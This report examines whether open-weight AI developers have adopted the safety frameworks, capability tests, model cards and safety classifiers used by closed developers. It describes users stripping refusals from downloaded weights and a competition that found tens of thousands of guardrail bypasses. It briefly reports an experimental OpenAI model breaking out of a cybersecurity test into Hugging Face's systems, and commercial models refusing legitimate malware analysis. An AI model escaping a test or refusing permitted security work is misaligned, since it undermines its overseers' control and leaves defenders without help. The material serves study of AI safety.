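# Have open-weight AI developers taken up the safety practices of regulated closed developers?

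## Four safety practices and what it means to take them up

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone with the right hardware can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's service, such as a chatbot or a programming interface. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their leading models closed. Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have released the weights of some or all of their leading models. OpenAI and Google have also released a few open models.

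Since 2023, closed developers have built up four safety practices. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities, test their models for those capabilities, report the results at release, and filter what users type and what the models answer. They started doing this under voluntary pledges, and laws in California and the European Union now require part of it. Developers of downloadable models can do many of the same things, but doing so does not always give the same protection.

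These models are often called "open source", but the term is loose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers don't release their training data and code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but licences are hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though its terms prohibited military use.

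The question matters because open models trail closed ones by only a few months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag between January and late May 2026 at four months, or six on a stricter count. It warned that the true gap may be larger because closed developers hold back some of their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. For cyberattack skills, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had measured a lag of four to seven months that summer.

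### What stays on the server and what travels with the weights

A closed developer can place safeguards inside the model and around it. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The safeguards around the model, called service-level safeguards, are filters on prompts and answers, monitoring for misuse, identity checks and account bans. These depend on the developer's own servers and are not included when a company publishes a model's weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research nonprofit, states that such measures work only as long as the developer has secure possession of the weights.

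Open-weight models keep their trained refusals when downloaded, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals quickly and cheaply by training the model further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have adapted specifically to disable safeguards. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this while adapting a model to an ordinary task, and standard tests often missed the damage.

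Filtering material out of the training data seems to last longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a joint experiment with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, in which filtering resisted hostile retraining more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. Other attempts have gone worse, including one mentioned by Casper and colleagues that had no effect on gpt-oss, the open models OpenAI released in August 2025. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. Nobody yet knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

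The developer of a closed model can withdraw an update that proves harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, and this deters many casual abusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

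Control on the developer's side can also hinder legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

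### The four practices

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the capabilities it regards as dangerous, explains how it will test for them and commits to a response if it finds them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the structure as nested if-then commitments: if a model crosses a given threshold, a given safeguard follows. The developer of a closed model can choose from increasingly strict responses. It can guard the weights better against theft, strengthen its filters, restrict the model to vetted customers or decline to release it to the public, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. Publishing the weights rules out most of these responses, because the developer can't vet everyone who downloads a free file, and protection against theft matters only until release.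 An open developer's framework is therefore essentially a rule about whether to publish the weights, when, and which version. For example, in the edition of Meta's framework that METR studied, Meta lets security for moderate-risk models depend on how it plans to release them, but confines high-risk models to a core research team, which rules out a public download.

A dangerous-capability test measures how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack, or how far it could escape human control. Zhang distinguishes automated assessments, probing by experts who try to draw out harmful help, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. No current test can rule a capability out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a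 lower bound on the worst the model can do. A closed developer can accept some of that uncertainty because it can watch how people use the model and tighten its safeguards later, whereas an open developer has to decide once whether to release the weights. An open developer also has to test altered versions of its model, since users will be able to modify it. For this reason the UK AI Security Institute calls measuring what an open model can do after hostile retraining a crucial step. Testing therefore remains more workable for open-weight models than the other practices do, but it is harder to do properly than for closed ones.

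To interpret the result of such a test, developers often compare the new model with an existing one, called a reference model, and judge how much danger the release would add, which is known as marginal risk. The argument is that if people can already download a model that gives the same help, one more makes little difference. This is reasonable, but the baseline moves as new models are released. A slightly more dangerous model passes the comparison, becomes available, and may then serve as the reference for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can compound into a large one.

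The third practice is the model report, also called a model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a model to give its test results, limitations and safeguards. A closed model's report can describe the product as people will use it, including its filters, whereas an open model's report describes a starting point for other developers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* explains that OpenAI avoided the name "system card" because others would build the models into their own systems, and that some of those builders would have to add safeguards to match the protections of OpenAI's service. An open model's report therefore also serves as guidance for the people who have to supply safeguards that the developer no longer can. Its usefulness depends on how detailed it is, and Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out, which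 makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeded in one model and failed in another.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and flags those that break a safety policy. Users of a closed service cannot switch it off, but they commonly get past it with clever prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 commercial systems. With downloaded weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to run the classifier too. The UK AI Security Institute still considers it useful for developers to release classifiers alongside open models, because they catch accidents, stop unskilled abusers, and save work for companies that want to build a safe product. OpenAI has published a classifier with open weights, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Releasing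 a classifier is different from running one, and a company that also offers its open model through its own website can filter every conversation there while the downloaded copies run with no filter.

### Levels of uptake

A developer might be said to have "adopted" a safety practice whether it has only signed a commitment or has gone as far as cancelling a launch. Uptake, meaning how far a developer has gone with a practice, has five levels: (1) the developer has promised the practice; (2) it has published the policy or tool; (3) it has carried out the practice and shown the results; (4) the results could delay or change a release; and (5) outsiders have checked the work.

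Suppose a company called Larkfield releases all its models with open weights. When it signs a pledge in May to publish a safety framework, it has only made a promise. In November it publishes the framework, which says that before every release Larkfield will test whether the new model gives a novice more help towards a biological weapon than a named reference model does, and will withhold the weights if so. The policy is now public, but outsiders can't tell whether the company employs anyone who could run the test. Larkfield carries out the practice the next spring, when it finishes a model, tests it as built, tests it again after its own staff have removed the refusals, and publishes both scores in the model report.

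The second score is higher than the reference model's, and this result changes the release. Larkfield postpones the download and offers the model for three months through its own filtered service while it trains a new version without the troubling material. It publishes the new version's weights once that version scores below the line. Offering a model through a controlled service before publishing its weights is called a staged release. A university group then downloads the model, repeats the test and gets much the same score, so outsiders have checked the result.

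If the first model had scored below the threshold, Larkfield would have released it on schedule, and outsiders could not have told whether it ever meant to keep its rule. Similarly, a real framework that has never stopped a release may be sound or empty. The best available clue is often whether the developer set the threshold, and chose who decides, before it saw the score.

Companies have stopped at different points on this path. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as having signed the Seoul commitments, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, without publishing the safety framework they had promised there. Meta did publish a framework, but Özcan and colleagues note that it then released a new series of open-weight models in 2025 with no public assessment against that framework. Among AI companies in general,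 signing a commitment does not reliably lead to keeping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarks and worst on the security of model weights.

The levels need not come in order, either. Outsiders can download an open-weight model and test it whether or not its developer has promised anything. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. That doesn't show what Z.ai had tested beforehand. A developer may also do more than it publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions that a company with fewer public commitments may have the stronger internal controls.

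### Why a similar document proves little

If Larkfield's framework reads much like Anthropic's, Larkfield may have copied it, or both companies may have been following the same rules or guidance. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Two companies that followed these texts would produce frameworks with the same basic structure even if they never looked at each other's work.

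Differences are just as hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores Anthropic's framework at 49 percent on governance, OpenAI's at 35, Microsoft's at 25 and Amazon's at 21. The study raises the possibility that Microsoft and Amazon have not made the effort to put their long experience of corporate governance into these documents, or that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to be specific. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. A citation, a reused test or shared wording that no law prescribes would be better evidence of borrowing. A change in practice soon after a particular event is also useful evidence, if the company had shown no sign of making it before.

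An open developer might come to a practice by any of these routes, and by several at once:

- A law covers the developer directly and requires the practice.
- The developer signs a voluntary pledge and later acts on it.
- It takes over a tool or method that somebody else has shared, such as a classifier, a test or a template for a framework.
- A government institute or research group tests its model and publishes the result, and the developer responds.
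- The government of its home country presses for the practice through standards, state testing or private requests.
- Its own staff find that a model can do something they are unwilling to put in everyone's hands.

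## 2023 to 2025: from voluntary pledges to published safety frameworks

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments on AI from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to report publicly each system's capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. The commitments therefore already included, in outline, two of the four practices: dangerous-capability tests and model reports. But none of the companies promised to say in advance which test result would stop a release.

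The companies agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights from hackers and insiders, and to release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this as treating weights as core intellectual property. A company could still keep both promises and publish its weights, as long as it did so deliberately and after considering the security risks. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before the announcement. Google and OpenAI kept their leading models closed and later released separate open ones.

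The commitments also covered very few models. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that they applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". An open developer whose models trailed the frontier could therefore sign the commitments and honor them without testing any of the models it released.

### What companies signed in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out these main duties:

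- **Thresholds.** Each company defines the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it can adequately reduce that risk. It explains how it chose the threshold, gives examples, and checks how close its models are. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the line.
- **Mitigations.** The company explains how it will keep risks below the threshold, for example by changing how a model behaves or by securing unreleased weights.
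- **Halting.** The company sets out what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. In the extreme case, where no mitigation is good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **Publication.** The company publishes a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. It also reports publicly on how it carries out its promises, unless doing so would raise risks or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit.

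The first sixteen signatories included Meta, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, all of which release open-weight models. The UK government's press release highlighted the Chinese and Emirati signatories because they too had promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Four more companies, including MiniMax, joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, although Chinese developers made a separate domestic pledge in December 2024.

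The Seoul text has no special rule for open-weight models. Its security commitment covers only "unreleased" weights, as in the 2023 White House text, and its promise not to deploy a dangerous model applies equally to downloadable models and chatbots. Its scope is slightly wider than the White House text's because it includes models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them. A model some months behind could still fall outside it.

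### How a framework works, and which parts need the weights to stay private

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. When METR compared the existing policies in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed ones. By December 2025, METR could compare twelve policies.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company tests for this at set times and tries to draw out the model's full ability so that the tests don't underestimate it. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must guard the weights more closely against theft and put stronger safeguards around the model's use before deploying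 it. Other provisions cover who is responsible for these steps and how the company may change the policy.

METR counts nine such elements. The last column of the table below compares them with what a developer can still control after publishing a model's weights.

| Element | Policies that have it, of 12 | What open release does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Nothing; they work the same way |
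| Drawing out the model's full ability in tests | 7 | Makes it harder, because users can retrain the model |
| Set times for tests | 9 | Later tests can warn people but cannot lead to a recall |
| Security for weights | 11 | It matters only until release |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Trained refusals travel with the model, but users can remove them; filters and monitoring stay behind |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | They work only before release |
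| Conditions for halting development | 8 | They can stop the next model, but not other people's changes to this one |
| Accountability | 12 | Nothing |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | New safeguards reach only models not yet released |

Closed developers designed the first frameworks, and these counts reflect that. Nearly every policy includes deployment safeguards and security for model weights, the elements that open release weakens most. The least common element is a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, which matters more for open developers than for closed ones.

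Meta's policy has all nine elements. NVIDIA's, called Frontier AI Risk Assessment, has five: security for weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting development, accountability and updating. METR does not credit it with capability thresholds or with conditions for halting deployment, which for an open developer would determine when to withhold the weights. NVIDIA instead assigns a model a risk category based on its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. It considers large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Intended use is a weak guide for a model that anyone can download, since whoever downloads it decides how to use it.

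### Meta's framework of February 2025

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit in France. It was the first detailed framework from a major developer that released its leading models openly, and Meta said in the document that it intended to keep releasing them that way.

In version 1.1 of the framework, Meta (2025) starts from outcomes rather than abilities. It names six catastrophes it wants to prevent, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. In one, a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network entirely without human help. In another, a small group with little skill produces a known weapon of medium impact. For each catastrophe, Meta describes one or more "threat scenarios", or ways somebody could cause it, then lists the abilities a model would need to help and tests for them. Meta justified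 this design by arguing that an ability on its own may do no harm, and that the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than the technology.

Meta uses the assessment to assign a model one of three risk levels. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta then stops development and limits access to a few experts. A high-risk model would significantly help someone carry out a threat scenario but would not make it possible. Meta does not release such a model, limits access to a core research team, and works to reduce the risk to moderate. A moderate-risk model would not give significant help, and Meta can release it.

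On paper this is a real rule for an open developer, but several features made it looser than it looks.

Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's model could not meet that test. Meta also counted only catastrophes that nobody could already bring about "with existing tools and resources", which include other companies' AI. Meta's obligations would therefore have shrunk as other companies' models improved. Comparisons with a reference model carry this risk because the baseline can move.

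A critical rating could also lead Meta to change the framework itself. If Meta found that a model enabled a scenario, it would look for remaining barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. It would add any it found to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then drop from critical to high. This is somewhat reasonable, since someone with a weapon design still has to build the weapon, but it lets a company change its threshold after seeing the result.

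The framework also set no numerical thresholds, so an outsider who repeated Meta's tests would not have known what score counted as high. Meta wrote that the science of testing was too immature to support fixed measures of how much help a model gives, and that senior managers would therefore make the final judgment with advice from experts.

Finally, the document's definitions limited "frontier AI" to models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, which is narrower than the Seoul wording. That may help explain why Meta published no assessment of its 2025 open-weight models. The document would not have required one if Meta did not consider them frontier models.

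Version 1.1 is hard to date. An archived copy carries the same date as the original, 3 February 2025, and Meta's later change log has no entries between that day and April 2026. Any changes were probably small.

### The rewrite of April 2026

Meta published version 2, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the next day, described it as significantly updated and more rigorous, but the framework's most visible change suggests less rigor.

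| Risk level | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (in version 2, "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

Meta now allows itself to go ahead at every risk level, provided it has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk to moderate. The policy no longer starts from a flat prohibition, but how much this changes is debatable. Under the old version, Meta was also supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and it could presumably have released the model after that.

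Other changes make the framework stricter. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it is a material factor, so more models should qualify. Meta now decides which catastrophes count by considering what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer removes a danger from the list. The baseline can still shift in Meta's human studies, where the comparison group may use existing AI models. Meta has also removed the step that let it add scenarios and then lower a critical rating, and has added loss of control as a risk domain. The framework applies to any model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's own earlier models, or that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the model leads the field.

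Version 2 also has numerical thresholds that outsiders can check. For cyberattacks, Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, in which it must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. If the model's success rate stays below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If the rate reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and does not deploy it before running harder tests. The high rating becomes final if, for instance, the model breaks through a realistic corporate network without setting off any standard alarm, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

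For open-weight models, Meta says it will test more than the version it plans to publish. It will train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most a user could get out of it, and it may also test a version with the refusals removed. When it evaluates its safeguards, it will assume an attacker who can retrain the model. Few published frameworks address retraining so directly. If Meta applies this strictly, "deploy with mitigations" should mean nearly the same as "do not release" for a high-risk open model, because nobody has yet shown a safeguard that reliably survives retraining.

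The section on chemical and biological weapons is harder to reconcile with that. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that, on a test of dangerous biology questions, refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical set of attacks. Once a model is downloaded, no monitoring catches the unsafe answers, and Meta does not specify whether the typical attacks include retraining. It does say it may raise the figures if the way it deploys a model increases the risk.

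The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now make the decisions, whereas version 1.1 referred only to "a leadership team". Meta also promised a public report with every frontier release, and a prompt update if it later makes a closed model open.

### Does Meta still open its leading models?

Meta soon used that last provision. Muse Spark, its first major model under version 2, was closed. Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) that layered mitigations and "deployment safeguards" had made the risks acceptable for release in Meta AI, its own assistant. This conclusion depends partly on controls that downloadable weights would not include.

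Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported a new version of Muse Spark in July. In August Meta released a much smaller open model with 30 billion parameters (weights), described in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this as version 1.2 of the closed model. Version 1.3 was already out, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, had reported in early September that Meta would not say whether it would open that version.

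Meta has returned to releasing strong open models, but not its newest. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though its competitors are Chinese models that came out months earlier. Meta opened an older version after launching a newer one, which resembles a staged release. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework listed staged release as a possible safeguard, but Meta has not said that it chose this order for safety reasons.

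*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that Meta evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its newly named "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. This is more than Meta did for its open models of 2025, but it did not say in the announcement whether it had tried to undo that training, as a user could. Meta put the detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The weights, which two desktop computers can run, were available on the day of the announcement, before the full report.

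### Who published by the deadline

By March 2025, a month after the summit in France, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and it still counted twelve that December. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul. The six signatories that had not published were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, four of which release open-weight models. Meta, also an open developer, met the deadline, so open release did not make it impossible, but the companies that missed it were disproportionately open developers. Some of them may have reasoned that the pledge did not yet apply to them because their models were not at the frontier, although the deadline covered every signatory.

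The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Z.ai in its indicator table of eight companies as having signed in Seoul and published a framework that it is still putting into practice. METR leaves Z.ai off its list. The two may differ because the institute relies partly on companies' survey answers, while METR lists documents and quotes from them. METR's list is the safer guide to what the public could read at the end of 2025.

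The institute records Meta's framework as published but could not establish how far the company had implemented it. It says the same of Google DeepMind, a closed developer, so this weakness is not limited to open developers. Anthropic and xAI get the best rating, substantial implementation, based on their own survey answers. The institute lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories. DeepSeek did not set out conditions for releasing weights until the second half of 2026.

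### Do these documents bind anyone?

A summary on the legal news site JD Supra called the White House promises "non-binding duties", and the Seoul pledge set no penalty for missing its deadline. A company that does publish a framework can also rewrite it, so the framework may describe only what the company currently finds convenient. The Seoul text expressly allows signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Meta went as far as replacing "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations".

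The usual argument for publication is that it lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it said. The Seoul signatories partly accepted this when they promised to report on their own compliance and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it. Publication has helped to a degree. METR could name the companies that had published nothing. Because Meta had published a framework to assess against, Özcan and colleagues could point to a missing assessment. The change log at the end of Meta's framework also shows that the company softened its wording.

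Outsiders can check an open developer more thoroughly than a closed one. Meta makes this case for itself in both versions of its framework, arguing that independent researchers can measure what a model does once its weights are public. They can retrain it, remove its refusals and compare its score on the hacking exercises with the 75 percent threshold. Version 1.1 gave them no such threshold. But researchers can download the model only when everyone else can, so a bad result can only embarrass the developer or influence its next release.

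Part of the objection is also out of date. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so they can now break the law by breaking a commitment, although they still choose most of what they commit to.

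## December 2023 to 2026: safety classifiers released as open models

Meta introduced the design for open safety classifiers in December 2023 with Llama Guard, and most later ones are variations on it. IBM and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and then missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, but both have released classifiers. Alibaba, which never signed, has released one too.

### How Llama Guard works

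Companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft already offered tools for moderating online content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave four reasons why these tools did not suit chatbots. They did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a model answers, and they applied a fixed policy. Developers could use them only through the provider's servers and so could not retrain them for their own needs. The tools also relied on small models that were less capable than large language models. Meta wanted a classifier that people could download and adapt.

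Llama Guard is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta trained further to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The team took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, so an open developer built its first classifier partly on a closed developer's data. An internal Llama model then answered the prompts, sometimes complying and sometimes refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who probe models for harmful behaviour, labelled each prompt and answer as safe or unsafe and named the type of harm. The team trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled examples and tested it on the rest.

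To check a conversation, a developer's software sends Llama Guard a text with four parts:

1. the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
2. a list of harm categories, with a description of each
3. the conversation
4. the format of the verdict

Llama Guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard classifies the question as safe and the answer as unsafe, in the criminal planning category.

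A developer who wants different rules can edit Llama Guard's list of categories. Meta trained the model for this by removing categories from the list during training. When Meta removed the category that an example violated, it also changed the correct verdict to "safe", so the model learned to judge only by the categories listed. Meta then tested Llama Guard on prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy. The test used a measure that summarises accuracy across all thresholds, on which 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when Meta added descriptions and a few worked examples to OpenAI's categories. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856.

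### Missed harms and false alarms

Before writing its first word, Llama Guard calculates the probability that the word should be "unsafe". The developer chooses the threshold at which the software blocks text. If Llama Guard gave the tiger answer a probability of 0.6, the software would block it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Inan and colleagues published error figures for Llama Guard at a threshold of 0.5. Of the prompts it flagged, 88.0 percent were unsafe (its precision), and it caught 86.4 percent of all the unsafe prompts (its recall). But nearly half the prompts in Meta's data were unsafe, and the share among real users' prompts is much smaller. In ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot, roughly 7 percent are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

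Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, 70 of them unsafe. Meta's figures imply that Llama Guard wrongly flags about 11 percent of safe prompts, the rate used in the middle row of this table. The other two rows use invented numbers to show what happens when the developer moves the threshold.

| Threshold | Unsafe prompts caught | Unsafe prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
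|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (invented) | 66 | 4 | 220 | 23% |
| 0.5 (from Meta's figures) | 60 | 10 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.9 (invented) | 45 | 25 | 20 | 69% |

At 0.5, most alarms are false, even though the classifier was right 88 percent of the time in Meta's test. Harmless prompts outnumber unsafe ones so heavily that even a modest error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct ones. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because ordinary chat is easier to recognize as harmless than prompts from a dataset about harm.

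A medical service might accept the top row and a creative-writing tool the bottom row, but in practice many developers never make the choice. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a newer classifier, uses 0.5 as the standard setting. It explains that tuning the setting properly requires knowing what share of real traffic is unsafe, which developers often don't know.

### What later classifiers added

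Other companies copied and extended the basic design. The table lists the main releases. Most dates come from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers.

| Date | Developer and classifier | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Meta, Llama Guard 2 and 3 | Newer base models, eight languages and a small 1-billion-parameter version |
| 2024 | Google, ShieldGemma | A choice of sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters; a 2025 successor checks images |
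| 2024 | IBM, Granite Guardian | A permissive licence; later versions accept criteria that the user writes |
| 2024 | NVIDIA, Aegis | Separate "permissive" and "defensive" versions |
| 2025 | Meta, Llama Guard 4 | Images as well as text |
| 2025 | NVIDIA, Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 23 categories, and training data adapted to different cultures |
| September 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3Guard | Three severity levels, checks during an answer, 119 languages |
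| 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Reasoning about a policy that the user writes |
| 2026 | NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | User-written policies for text and images, with optional reasoning |
| August 2026 | Mistral, Shieldstral | User-written yes/no questions about text and images, in a small model |

Several of these classifiers were built directly on another company's model. NVIDIA, for example, built its 2025 classifier on Meta's Llama 3.1. This is stronger evidence of borrowing than two safety frameworks having a similar structure.

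Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025 (Qwen, 2025). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) cites Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, as widely adopted tools. One of the two weaknesses it aims to fix is that existing open classifiers needed the whole answer before they could judge it, so a user might read harmful text before the filter reacted. One version of Qwen3Guard judges each token, or fragment of a word, as the main model produces it, so the service can stop the answer partway through. Alibaba found this version only modestly less accurate than the one that reads complete answers.

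Qwen3Guard also has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To create training examples for it, Alibaba trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and labelled a text controversial when the two disagreed. A developer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which blocks controversial texts, or in loose mode, which allows them. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, objects that this forces a developer to accept or reject all the doubtful cases together. Its system lets the developer set the categories and the threshold separately for each request.

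The two modes also make Alibaba's headline results look better than they are, because Alibaba counted whichever mode did better on each test. Alibaba measured performance with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On ToxicChat the loose mode scored 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9, while on Aegis the strict mode scored 91.4 and the loose mode 76.0. Using the better score on each test, Alibaba reported an average of 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard on seven English tests of prompt classification, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competitor. But a user has to pick one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard.

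OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes. The developer using it writes one, and the model reasons through that policy before giving a verdict. This suits a company whose rules are unusual or change often, but it leaves the hard part, writing the policy, to the developer. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a similar classifier, states that the model may label a risk safe if the current policy doesn't cover it.

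Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The developer asks it a question such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model answers yes or no. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the formula for its score, where z is the raw number that the model assigns to each answer:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

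If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5, which is also the default threshold. Mistral taught the model to follow the question by pairing the same harmful text with different questions. For example, a text that encourages arson should get a yes when the question is about violence and a no when it is about a related harm that the text doesn't contain. Without safety training, the underlying model never flagged a violation.

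In Mistral's own tests on text, Shieldstral and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard both averaged an F1 of 84.9 percent. Mistral's claim that Shieldstral "outperforms" models up to seven times its size is therefore overstated, since gpt-oss-safeguard is about seven times its size. On a test of unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 percent and Shieldstral 91.3. Shieldstral's real advantage is that it is cheaper to run, because it has 3 billion parameters and answers in a single word instead of a long chain of reasoning.

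### Political content and weapons

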